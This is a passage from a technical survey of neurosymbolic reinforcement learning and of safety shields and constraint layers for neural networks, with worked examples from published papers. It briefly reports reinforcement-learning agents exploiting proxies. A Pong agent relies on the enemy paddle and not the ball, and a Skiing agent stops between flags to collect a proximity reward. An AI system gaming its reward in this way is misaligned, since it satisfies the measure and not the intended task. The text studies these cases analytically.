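For the last game, the researchers replaced the condition `is_bigger` with `same_color` in the rules. The neural agent got no such help, so this row shows how easily a person can edit the policy, not how well the policy adapts unaided.

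The policy depends on the weights as well as the rules. When the researchers set every weight to 1 and kept the rules, the score on Loot fell from 5.66 to 0.51, slightly below random play. The agent can take only one action at a time, and the weights determine which rule prevails. By contrast, an engineer can discard ∂ILP's weights after training, because several rules may derive the same conclusion without conflict.

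Rule names can also be misleading. In 3Fishes, the rule `up_to_eat` applies when the other fish is bigger than the agent. It has the same conditions as `down_to_dodge` but a higher weight, so the agent swims up. Swimming up may be a good way to escape, in which case only the name is wrong. The researchers added the names to make the rules easier to read.

### The Pong agent that watched the wrong object

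NUDGE's search favours rules that agree with the neural agent, so it may well copy that agent's bad habits. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes an example of such a habit. Its agents, called SCoBots, turn objects into readable concepts, such as the distance between two objects, and use only these concepts to choose actions. A small neural network first learns the policy, and the VIPER algorithm then converts that policy into a decision tree.

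In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The SCoBot played well, but its decision tree compared the height of its own paddle with the enemy's and made little use of the ball. The game's program makes the enemy's paddle follow the ball, and their heights have a correlation of 99.6 per cent. The ball also flickers on screen, which may make the enemy's paddle the more reliable signal.

To test this reading, Delfosse and colleagues made the enemy paddle invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBot and ordinary neural agents dropped to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that influence a network, did not reveal the fault in the neural agents because they marked both paddles and the ball. The tree exposed it because it showed how the policy used the objects.

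The researchers then removed the enemy from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The new agent could play with the enemy visible or hidden, and it averaged 17.5 on the normal game, compared with 17.2 before. This involved changing the agent's vocabulary and retraining it, which is a bigger intervention than swapping one condition in a finished rule.

Readable concepts also let people write extra rewards, with mixed results. In Kangaroo, the agent is supposed to climb to its captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. A reward for progress towards the joey made the agent finish the level every time. In Skiing, a reward for being near the flags made the agent stop between them, and the researchers had to add a second reward for speed.

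### BlendRL: rules and a network share control

Rules handle routes and goals well but are clumsy at dodging and aiming. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, a paper presented in 2025, therefore combined a logic policy with a neural one:

```
final probability = β · neural(image) + (1 − β) · logic(objects)
```

The share β depends on the state, and weighted rules can set it. In Kangaroo, these rules give the network more control when a monkey or a coconut is close, and give the logic policy more control when nothing is around. The logic policy runs on NEUMANN's message passing, which made it possible to train in more than 500 copies of Seaquest at once, compared with about 100 for the older table-based method.

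GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the rules by translating English versions given in its prompts, such as "Go up if the player is on the ladder". It succeeded every time when given five example rules from another game, but always failed without examples, often because it got the format wrong.

| Game | PPO | DQN | NUDGE | BlendRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,696 | 3,058 | 12,619 | 2,739 |
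| Seaquest | 837 | 2,794 | 64 | 4,204 | 4,425 |
| Donkey Kong | 2,080 | 253 | 122 | 3,541 | 7,320 |

The Kangaroo result is less impressive than it looks. BlendRL played a modified game that had no falling coconuts and repeated the first stage, while the PPO score is identical to the one in the SCoBots paper, which used the unmodified game. That paper also gives a PPO score of 13,297 on an older version of Kangaroo. Seaquest is the fairest comparison because the researchers left it unchanged, and BlendRL clearly leads the other agents there.

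With the enemies or barrels removed from all three games, PPO scored zero, while BlendRL still collected some reward. Randomly hiding objects from BlendRL considerably reduced its performance. If the object list lacks a nearby monkey, the blending rules may leave control with the logic policy, which has no rule for monkeys.

### What remains checkable

An engineer can still read BlendRL's action rules and blending rules, but neither set of rules can forbid an action. Suppose the logic policy gives a dangerous action a probability of 0, the network gives it 0.1, and the network's weight, β, is 0.05. The agent then takes the action in 0.5 per cent of steps, so it has a 39 per cent chance of taking it at least once in 100 steps. BlendRL's training also discourages values of β close to 0 or 1, to keep both policies in use. The logic policy does not give zeros either, because it ends in a softmax.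 In an example from Shindo and colleagues, the softmax turns scores of 0.27 for "up" and 0.72 for "right" into probabilities of 39 and 61 per cent.

The paper mentions that a hard switch could replace the mixture, so that the policy with the larger share acts alone. A proof about the rules would then cover every moment when the logic policy has control. Those are mostly quiet moments, because the network takes over when an enemy is near.

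The predicates need checking as well, because a reader who sees only `closeby(Player, Monkey)` can't tell how closeness is computed. In the code printed in the BlendRL paper, the function for "close by" applies a sigmoid to the distance. An ordinary sigmoid rises with its input, so a distant monkey would count as closer than one beside the player. The listing may be a simplified version of the code that ran.

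Several newer systems use rules mainly to speed up the training of a neural agent. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) biases a DQN agent towards the actions that a partial set of rules recommends, such as picking up a key that matches the door's colour. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) guides PPO with similar rules. *Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* (2026) uses logic in pretraining and reports outperforming its baselines on a version of Atari with continuous controls. Like soft constraints, rules that only steer training don't guarantee how the agent will behave afterwards. *GRAIL* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that people or GPT-4o had to program the link between concepts and observations for the agents above.

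### Reading a policy and proving a requirement

Jiang and Luo give safety checks as one reason for making policies readable. The papers on NLRL, NUDGE, SCoBots and BlendRL report scores and explanations, but no proofs that a policy meets a requirement. Delfosse and colleagues produced the Pong tree with VIPER, a tool from a 2018 paper on verifiable reinforcement learning, but they used it to make the policy readable.

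The GetOut policy can violate the requirement "if `closeby` is at least 0.9, jump", even though its first rule is almost identical to that requirement. When `closeby` is 0.9, the jump rule scores 0.517, but `right_go_to_door` can score up to 0.562 if the agent has the key and the door is clearly to its right. When `right_go_to_door` scores higher, the agent keeps running and either gets out of the enemy's reach or runs into it. With these weights, the jump rule is certain to score highest only when `closeby` exceeds 0.98.

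An engineer could raise the weight of the jump rule to 0.7. That rule would then score at least 0.63 whenever `closeby` is 0.9 or more, while no other printed rule can exceed 0.562, because a rule's conditions never have a value above 1. An agent that runs only the printed rules and always takes the top action would therefore jump in every game state where `closeby` is at least 0.9. As with ∂ILP, the trained network also contains rules that the printout omits, and the engineer would have to remove them first.

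Even then, the proof establishes only that the agent jumps. Proving that jumping saves the agent would require a model of how the enemy moves and how far the agent can leap. If an agent must never take a certain action, engineers can also leave the policy unchanged and put a shield between it and the game.

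## Filtering unsafe actions: probabilistic logic shields

A shield checks the actions that a policy proposes without using the policy's internals, so the policy can be any neural network. The check requires a safety specification and a model of how the environment reacts, and people have to supply both.

### A shield that plans ahead

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) explain their method with a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. To limit wear, each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. An agent learns when to open the valve so that the heater uses as little energy as possible.

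The specification is a formula in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. The model covers only how the water level can change, so the agent has to learn the heater's energy use by trial and error.

An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the agent picks actions and the environment picks any reaction that the model allows. It marks every state that violates the specification. Next it marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, and it repeats this until it finds no more. The shield permits an action only if every possible reaction leads to an unmarked state. For the tank, the game has 602 states, most of them unmarked.

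The resulting shield refuses to open the valve above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is still safe, but three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could raise it to 100. A one-second lookahead would miss this.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never violates the specification as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

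Tests of the shields used two grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The car had to drive around a block without hitting a wall. It never crashed with a shield, while an unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the score. Where the paper reports a time, computing each shield took about two seconds or less. However, the shields took their inputs directly from the simulators, so these tests did not require detecting walls in images.

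### Reweighting actions

The shield in this scheme needs a yes or a no, but a camera network might give an obstacle a probability of 0.8. Rounding that up to 1 loses the uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) keeps the probability and uses it to change how often the agent takes each action.

They write the safety rules in ProbLog, the language that DeepGraphLog extends. Here is a small program for a car that can go forward or turn left:

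```
0.5::act(forward); 0.5::act(left).
0.8::obstacle(front).
0.9::crash ← obstacle(front), act(forward)
safe ← not crash
```

The first line is the policy's output, and the semicolon means the car takes exactly one of the two actions. The second line comes from the camera network. The third means driving forward into an obstacle causes a crash 90 per cent of the time.

Weighted model counting gives the probability that each action is safe. For "forward" it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and for "left" it is 1. The shield multiplies these values by the policy's probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1:

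```
P(safe|s)  = sum over all actions of π(a|s) · P(safe|s,a)
new π(a|s) = π(a|s) · P(safe|s,a) / P(safe|s)
```

| Action | Old policy | P(safe) | Product | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.64 = 0.22 |
| left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.64 = 0.78 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.64 | 1 |

This is Bayes' rule. The new policy is the probability of each action given that the outcome is safe.

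The calculation is differentiable, so training can adjust the policy network through the shield. With a shield that only rejects actions, the usual training method updates the network as if it had made every choice itself, although the shield made some of them. Yang and colleagues point out that the agent may then never learn the best policy, even if the shield identifies safe actions perfectly. Their program also computes the safety of every available action at each step, so the network can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it.

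Training through the shield will still favour "forward" despite the risk if the action brings a large reward and usually ends well. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss, −log P(safe|s), calculated for the new policy. In the example, the new policy is safe with probability 0.22 × 0.28 + 0.78, or about 0.84, so the loss is 0.17. A coefficient α sets how much this loss counts relative to the reward.

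### How much the formula guarantees

The shield lowers the probability of "forward" from 50 to 22 per cent but doesn't forbid it. In this situation the car still crashes about 16 per cent of the time. If it meets ten such obstacles, with independent outcomes, the chance of at least one crash is 82 per cent.

Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one in every state, if safety is measured by the probability that the program computes. The size of the improvement depends on how much the actions differ in safety. If both actions were safe with a probability of 0.28, the shield would leave the policy at 50–50.

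The improvement also depends on the network. Suppose the policy gives "forward" a probability of 99.9 per cent and "left" 0.1 per cent. The shield lowers "forward" only to 99.6 per cent, although turning left is perfectly safe. A shield like the one Alshiekh and colleagues built would make the car turn left here if its model treated the obstacle as real. In the probabilistic method, only the safety loss discourages such a policy. The loss rises to 1.26, which pushes the network towards "left" during training, but like any soft constraint, it does not guarantee how the trained network will behave.

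The formula forbids an action whose probability of being safe is 0, as long as the policy gives some safer action a nonzero probability. If the sensors are perfect and the rules contain no probabilities, every action is either safe or unsafe, and the probabilistic shield becomes an ordinary one. Yang and colleagues also prove that training converges to an optimal policy in this case, but the theorem they rely on guarantees only a local optimum when a neural network represents the policy.

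The probability covers only the steps the program describes. A program that models only one step ahead can rate a move into a dead end as perfectly safe, because the crash comes two steps later.

This guarantee is therefore much weaker than the one for the water tank. If the model is correct, Alshiekh and colleagues rule out violations for as long as the agent runs, whereas Yang and colleagues guarantee only that the shield does not make the next few steps more dangerous, and only if the program's probabilities are correct.

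### Fires, ghosts and grass

Yang and colleagues tested their method in three simulated environments, each with an easier and a harder version. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a 15 × 15 grid without touching stationary fires. In Pacman, the fires are ghosts that move. In Car Racing, the agent drives around a track without touching the grass.

They compared it with PPO, the standard method without a shield, and with VSRL, which rejects unsafe actions. A variant called ε-VSRL accepts any proposed action with a small probability, to imitate distrust of the sensors. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps from five random starts. Yang and colleagues rescaled the returns and the violations separately for each environment. These are the returns, for which higher is better:

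| Environment | PPO | VSRL, perfect sensors | Probabilistic, perfect sensors | VSRL, noisy sensors | ε-VSRL, noisy sensors | Probabilistic, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Stars 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
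| Car Racing 1 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

And these are the violations during training:

| Environment | PPO | VSRL, perfect sensors | Probabilistic, perfect sensors | VSRL, noisy sensors | ε-VSRL, noisy sensors | Probabilistic, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
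| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The probabilistic shield has or ties for the fewest violations in nearly every row, usually without losing reward. It still allows many violations in Pacman 1, where a value of 1 stands for 7,000. Its value there is 0.65 even with perfect sensors, which means about 4,500 violations, or roughly one collision with a ghost every 130 steps. The shields almost eliminated violations only in Stars 1, where fires stay put and moves are deterministic.

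The results are weak evidence about noisy sensors, because the sensors treated as noisy are neural networks with an accuracy above 99 per cent, measured on 100 images. Averaged over the six rows, the probabilistic shield scores 0.34 for violations with perfect sensors and 0.33 with noisy ones, while VSRL scores 0.58 and 0.55. The gap between the two methods is about as large with perfect sensors, so most of it probably comes from training through the shield and from the safety loss, not from better handling of uncertainty. The researchers also chose α separately for each environment to minimise violations, which favours their method over plain VSRL.

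In Stars 1 with noisy sensors, removing the safety loss from the full method raised the return from 0.74 to 0.95, but it also raised the violation score from 0.01 to 0.29. The agent without this loss got a higher return by taking risks that the shield made less likely but did not rule out.

Looking further ahead also lowered the violation score in Pacman, from 0.82 with a one-step program to 0.65 with two steps and 0.57 with three. But evaluating a four-step program took 27 seconds, because the compiled circuit grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that multi-step programs may be cumbersome to specify exactly.

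### Wrong sensors and wrong models

The main objection to shields is that they depend on accurate perception and an accurate model of the world. The probabilistic shield handles uncertain sensor readings well but can't correct a wrong reading given with high confidence. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead, but the camera network gives it a probability of only 0.01. The program then rates "forward" as 99.1 per cent safe, and the policy stays at almost 50–50. The program calculates a 99.6 per cent probability that the new policy is safe, but the car actually has a 45 per cent chance of crashing.

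Car Racing shows what a poor model can do. With perfect sensors, VSRL drove onto the grass more often than PPO, which had no shield at all. Yang and colleagues blame the car's inertia, since the rules take no account of speed. Their printed rules have other gaps too:

```
in_grass ← grass(left), not grass(right), act(left)
in_grass ← grass(left), not grass(right), act(accelerate)
```

Two more rules cover grass on the right in the same way. If there is grass on both sides, no rule applies, and every action counts as safe. The car also has a sensor for grass in front, but none of the rules uses it. Writing the model as rules makes it possible to find these gaps by reading four lines, but someone still has to read them.

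Alshiekh and colleagues concede that needing a model is the main downside of their approach, but they argue that this need is unavoidable. If the safety of an action depends on the situation, no method can tell which actions to block without knowing something about the situation. They add that the model can be rough, as long as it allows for everything that could really happen. For example, a model in which up to 2 litres per second flow into the tank is still correct if the true maximum is 1.7.

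A violation of the model may also be noticeable while the system runs. If the water level rises by 5 litres in one second, this is evidence that the shield's model is wrong, and an engineer could use it to trigger an alarm. A wrong sensor reading that still looks plausible would not trigger the alarm. The mathematical guarantee no longer holds once the model is violated, because the game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent.

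Yang and colleagues reply that their program needs to cover only what matters for safety, and that using probabilities is more realistic than assuming perfect sensors. The probabilities let the guarantee account for sensor uncertainty, but it still depends on the perception network and the rules that produce them.

The Car Racing results give some evidence that a flawed model can still be useful. On the first track with perfect sensors, the full method cut the violation score from 0.60 to 0.21, despite the gaps in the rules. A version that used only the safety loss had a lower violation score, 0.14, and a higher return, 1.00 compared with 0.62. When the rules are unreliable, a penalty may work better than a filter because the agent can still learn from experience where the rules are wrong.

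### Rules mined from driving records

The tank's engineers could write down all the rules that matter in four lines. Traffic has many more rules, and some, such as keeping a comfortable distance from other cars, have no official number. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) extracts such rules from recorded driving and uses them as a shield.

They use Signal Temporal Logic, whose formulas set limits on measured quantities, such as "the distance to the nearest obstacle is always at least 0.48 metres". Each formula has a margin as well as a truth value. At a distance of 0.60 metres the margin is 0.12, and at 0.40 metres it is −0.08.

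The records contain only acceptable driving, so a formula that permits everything would fit them perfectly. Nukapotula and colleagues therefore create bad examples by altering the records, such as by making a car speed, tailgate or run a red light. They specify only which direction is worse, and the thresholds come from the data. A language model then proposes and edits formulas. The search rewards a formula for a large margin on the original records, and penalises it for accepting the altered ones and for being complicated.

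This procedure used the nuPlan driving logs to recover a rule to stop at red lights, minimum values for distance and time to collision, and speed limits that depend on the lane.

The researchers then used these rules to shield Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that was not involved in mining them. Acting as the driver, the model receives the front camera image about once a second and chooses to accelerate, coast, brake or make an emergency stop. For each choice, the shield predicts the next five steps. If the chosen action would break a rule and a vehicle or pedestrian is close, the shield replaces it with the action that has the largest margin. A weight can shift this decision towards the driver's preference.

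On Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark, the shield prevented most collisions:

| Shield | Driving score | Collisions | Red-light infractions | All infractions | Completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 14 | 13 | 20 | 32 |
| Largest margin only | 65.6 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 30 |
| Preference weight 0.2 | 65.1 | 9 | 5 | 12 | 31 |
| Preference weight 0.3 | 66.2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 31 |
| Preference weight 0.5 | 64.9 | 9 | 7 | 13 | 31 |

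(In four of the five rows, the total is smaller than collisions and red-light infractions added together, so it must count some events differently.)

The shielded versions completed only one or two fewer routes than the unshielded driver. Collisions rose and fell as the weight increased, so chance probably explains some of the differences between the shielded versions. All of them had far fewer infractions than the unshielded driver.

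The car still ran three red lights under the strictest shield, although "stop at red" was one of the mined rules. One possible reason is the condition that another road user must be close, which, taken literally, allows the car to run a red light on an empty road. The five-step prediction may also be too short or wrong.

Nukapotula and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only relative to the mined formula. In a second experiment, they tested a formula made up of rules for moving among pedestrians, which they mined from records of remotely driven robots. It detected only 52 per cent of 1,696 simulated contacts with people and raised a false alarm in 22 per cent of the periods without contact. Used as a shield, it still cut the share of episodes that ended in a collision from 38.1 to 18.5 per cent for one navigation network and from 30.1 to 5.2 per cent for another, with almost no change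 in how often they reached their goal. In these tests the simulator gave the shield the true position of every person, so the figures do not account for errors in perception.

People also still have to think of the dangers, because mining can miss a rule if nobody thought to simulate its violation. Some of the altered records showed robots keeping the wrong distance for the density of the crowd. The altered records had improved detection of this fault, but when the researchers left these examples out, the new formula kept only 4 per cent of that improvement.

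### Speed, acceleration and jerk

The Car Racing rules failed partly because they considered only the car's position. A car one metre from a wall is safe when parked but not when moving fast. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) compute shields that also limit speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and higher derivatives.

On a grid with fixed time steps, these quantities are differences between positions. A car at cells 82, 88 and 94 in three successive steps has a speed of 6 and an acceleration of 0. Suppose it must not pass cell 100 and can reduce its speed by at most 2 per step. If it brakes as hard as it can, it moves 4 cells, then 2, then 0, and stops at cell 100. If it reaches cell 95 at the same speed, it can no longer stop in time. A shield that checks only the current position would detect the problem too late, because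 cell 95 itself is harmless.

To enforce a limit on acceleration, the shield must store the current and previous positions, which it combines with the proposed next position to calculate the acceleration. Cano and colleagues prove that k stored positions are always enough to enforce a limit on the k-th derivative, and that some problems cannot be solved with fewer. The shield is then derived from the same kind of game as for the water tank, with short histories in place of single states.

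The number of histories grows quickly. A grid of 541 by 121 cells has 65,461 positions and about 4.3 billion pairs of positions. Cano and colleagues reduce the number of histories by solving the game first for position, then for speed, then for acceleration. At each stage, they discard every history that was found unsafe in the previous one.

They tested this on a laptop with a 60-second time limit. On the grid of 541 by 121 cells, with limits up to the fourth derivative, the staged method took 24 seconds, while both methods without stages ran out of time. With a higher top speed and looser limits, the early stages discarded nothing, and all three methods failed. The staged method is therefore fast mainly when the limits on speed and acceleration are tight.

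These shields guarantee safety against every disturbance the model allows, not just likely ones. The guarantee applies to a car that jumps from cell to cell in fixed time steps. Cano and colleagues leave open what it implies for a real car, which moves continuously.

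## Constraints as a training penalty or as an output layer

A shield for an agent chooses between actions. A classifier only reports labels, but developers can hold it to written rules in a similar way. Take a detector that gives every object in a road scene a score between 0 and 1 for each label, and reports the labels whose scores exceed a threshold such as 0.5. One sensible rule is that an emergency vehicle is a vehicle:

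```
vehicle ← emergency_vehicle
```

If the detector gives `emergency_vehicle` a score of 0.7 and `vehicle` 0.4, it reports an emergency vehicle that is not a vehicle. Developers can discourage this with a penalty during training (a soft constraint) or add a layer that corrects the scores (a hard constraint).

### Two penalties

The semantic loss from the background section, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, has this general formula:

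```
P    = sum, over all permitted combinations of labels, of
       (product of p for true labels) × (product of 1 − p for false labels)
loss = −log P
```

The rule forbids only "emergency vehicle but not vehicle", which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The permitted combinations therefore have a probability of 0.58, and the loss is 0.54. Its derivative is −1.2 with respect to `vehicle` and 1.0 with respect to `emergency_vehicle`. As with the fuzzy implication in the background section, training pushes the two scores in opposite directions almost equally hard, and only the labels in the training data can show which change is right.

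Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) use fuzzy truth values instead. Each predicate is a network output between 0 and 1, and fuzzy operators combine the outputs into a truth value for each example. For a rule about all objects, LTN then takes a kind of average over the examples:

```
truth of "for all x, φ(x)" = 1 − (mean of (1 − truth of φ(x))^p)^(1/p)
training: find the parameters θ that maximise the combined truth of all rules
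```

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Larger values of p give more weight to the worst examples. If a rule is completely true for 99 images and completely false for one, its truth is 0.99 with p = 1 and 0.90 with p = 2.

### Teaching a network about an extinct zebra

Wagner and Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, used LTN to query a trained image network and then change its behaviour. The network, GoogLeNet, has an output for "zebra" but none for "stripes". To add one, they collected 150 images of stripes and 150 without, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets using the activity in one of GoogLeNet's inner layers. They did the same for other concepts, including the horse family.

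They could then query GoogLeNet in logic. The rule "a striped member of the horse family is a zebra" had a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 images. The rule also explained why the network classified a picture of a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra.

To exclude quaggas from the class "zebra", Wagner and Garcez added a rule that a striped member of the horse family is not a zebra unless it is black and white. The rule's truth value rose from 0.09 to 0.94 after five rounds of further training. The quagga's value for "zebra" fell to 0.08, while its value for "striped member of the horse family" stayed at 0.97, so the network met the rule without losing its ability to recognise stripes. Wagner and Garcez give no figure for how well it still recognised ordinary zebras.

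They also describe earlier work that used the same method for fairness, with data on income, credit and reoffending. For the credit data, the researchers sorted men and women into risk classes and added a rule that a woman in a given class should default if and only if a man in the same class does. If LTN averages over the examples, this requires only equal default rates for the two groups. Training with such rules improved the fairness measures without reducing accuracy. But the risk classes came from the model's own assessments, so if the model wrongly puts many women in a high-risk class, it can satisfy the rule and still treat them unfairly.

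### Ninety per cent of predictions in violation

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) tested penalties on real driving scenes. It added 243 rules to ROAD, an existing collection of 22 videos of about eight minutes each. ROAD's 41 labels cover the kind of road user or traffic light, what it is doing and where it is. (ROAD has no general label for vehicles, so the example rule above is not among the 243.) Of the 243 rules, 214 forbid two labels from applying together, such as red and green for the same traffic light. Others limit an action to the road users that can perform it, so anything crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The rules permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

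Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six detectors without the rules. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90 per cent of each detector's predictions violated at least one rule, and most violated about two. All six detectors sometimes reported a traffic light as both red and green.

Many of the other violations may be less alarming. A prediction with no labels violates exactly two rules, because every object must be some kind of road user or traffic light, and every road user must have a location. Some of the violations therefore probably come from objects that the detector was not confident enough to label.

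The researchers then trained the detectors with a penalty based on fuzzy logic:

```
penalty = α × sum over all rules r of (1 − truth of r)
```

The experiments used the Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz operators, with α set to 1, 10 or 100. The detectors became more accurate on average, but the number of predictions that violated the rules never fell significantly.

Part of the explanation may be that rare violations add up. If each of the 243 rules failed for only 1 per cent of objects, independently of the others, 91 per cent of objects would violate at least one rule, even though the average truth of the rules could still be 0.99.

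Thresholding can also produce a violation when the penalty is tiny. With Łukasiewicz operators, scores of 0.51 for `emergency_vehicle` and 0.49 for `vehicle` give the rule a truth value of 0.98, so the penalty is only 0.02. But with a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports `emergency_vehicle` without `vehicle`.

Even a penalty of zero would mean only that the network satisfies the constraint on the training images. Wagner and Garcez point out that "for all" in LTN means all available examples, whereas in logic it can cover infinitely many.

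### Correcting the scores

A layer after the network can rule out such violations for every image. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* presents a simple one for rules like "an emergency vehicle is a vehicle":

```
final emergency_vehicle = emergency_vehicle
final vehicle           = max(vehicle, emergency_vehicle)
```

If the network scores `emergency_vehicle` at 0.7 and `vehicle` at 0.4, the layer raises `vehicle` to 0.7. The final score for `vehicle` is never below the one for `emergency_vehicle`, so any threshold that accepts `emergency_vehicle` also accepts `vehicle`. The layer could also satisfy the rule by lowering `emergency_vehicle` to 0.4, but with a threshold of 0.5, neither label would then be reported for the ambulance.

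Training through the layer requires a different loss. Suppose the object is an ordinary car, and the network gives `emergency_vehicle` 0.3 and `vehicle` 0.1. The layer raises `vehicle` to 0.3 by copying the other score. The usual cross-entropy loss would train the network to raise `emergency_vehicle`, since that raises the final score for `vehicle`. The modified loss gives `vehicle` credit for the copied score only if the object is an emergency vehicle. For the car, training then lowers `emergency_vehicle` and raises `vehicle`.

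*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that builds correction layers for more general rules. Users supply the number of network outputs and a text file with one rule per line. A rule can be a clause, such as "not red or not green", or a linear inequality between numerical outputs. Users can include the layer in training or attach it to a finished network they cannot modify.

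### The order of correction

The layers behind PiShield correct the outputs one at a time, in a fixed order, without returning to earlier ones. Suppose a detector gives `traffic_light` a score of 0.9, and the rules allow a traffic light only one colour. The scores for the colours depend on where the layer starts:

| | Red | Amber | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
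| Red first, green last | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Green first, red last | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

In the second row, the layer keeps red at 0.8. The clause "not traffic light or not red or not green" then limits green to the larger of 1 − 0.9 and 1 − 0.8, which is 0.2. Both corrected predictions satisfy the rules, but only the first would stop the car. Before choosing an order, developers therefore have to decide which outputs they trust most or which errors would be worst.

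Starting with the wrong outputs could also leave the layer with no valid value for a later one. Suppose the rules are that an emergency vehicle is a vehicle and that a vehicle is not a traffic light, and the scores are 0.7 for `emergency_vehicle` and 0.8 for `traffic_light`. If the layer keeps both scores, `vehicle` must be at least 0.7 under the first rule and at most 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 under the second, which is impossible.

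To avoid this, the method derives in advance the rules that follow from the given ones. Here, one such rule is that an emergency vehicle is not a traffic light. The layer therefore lowers `traffic_light` to 0.3 before it reaches `vehicle`, whose score must now be at least 0.7 and at most 0.7. The layer sets it to 0.7, and all the rules hold.

To find these extra rules, the method removes the outputs from the rules one by one, starting with the last. Some rules set a lower limit for the last output and others an upper limit. For each such pair, the method adds a rule that the lower limit must not exceed the upper one, which no longer involves the last output. After repeating this for the other outputs, the layer can correct the scores from first to last. When it reaches an output, the earlier ones satisfy all the added rules, so there is always a value between the limits. Later corrections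 cannot undo earlier ones, so every rule holds once the layer has corrected the last output, provided that the original rules do not contradict each other.

The same procedure works for linear inequalities. Suppose a network generates patient records with the lowest, average and highest haemoglobin level, in grams per decilitre. The average must lie between the other two, and the highest must not exceed 20:

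| | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 22 | 14 | 18 |
| Lowest first, highest last | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Highest first, lowest last | 14 | 14 | 18 |

When the layer starts with the lowest level, the added rules limit that value to 20, and the layer then raises the other two. All three inequalities hold, but the record describes a patient whose haemoglobin stayed constant at an unusually high level. Starting with the highest level changes only the number that was clearly wrong.

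The number of added rules can grow very quickly. Giunchiglia and colleagues note that when the rules are clauses, even deciding whether any prediction is permitted is NP-complete. No method can therefore be expected to work efficiently for every set of rules.

### What correction does to accuracy

Giunchiglia and colleagues made the first corrections on ROAD-R with a solver rather than PiShield. For each prediction, the solver took about a millisecond to return a permitted version that kept the total weight of the changed labels as low as possible. One version of the method weighted all labels equally. Another gave a label more weight if the detector was usually good at recognising it and had given it a clear score.

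The results below are averages over the six detectors. They use frame mean average precision, a measure of how well a detector finds and labels objects, on which a perfect detector scores 100:

| Method | Average precision | Predictions that violate a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 29.6 | over 90% |
| Penalty only (Łukasiewicz) | 30.3 | no significant reduction |
| Solver, fewest changes | 29.3 | none |
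| Solver, weighted changes | 29.6 | none |
| Penalty and weighted solver | 30.4 | none |

The solver removed every violation but barely changed the accuracy. Almost all the improvement in accuracy came from the penalty. The researchers chose the best α and threshold for each detector, so the small gains are probably slightly overstated.

Stoian and colleagues report better results when the correction layer is part of training. On ROAD-R, average precision rose from 28.8 to 30.3. For generated tables, the layer ruled out impossible records and made the data more useful for training classifiers. When classifiers were trained on the generated records and tested on real data, their average F1 score rose from 0.430 to 0.458 across five types of generator and five datasets with up to 31 inequalities.

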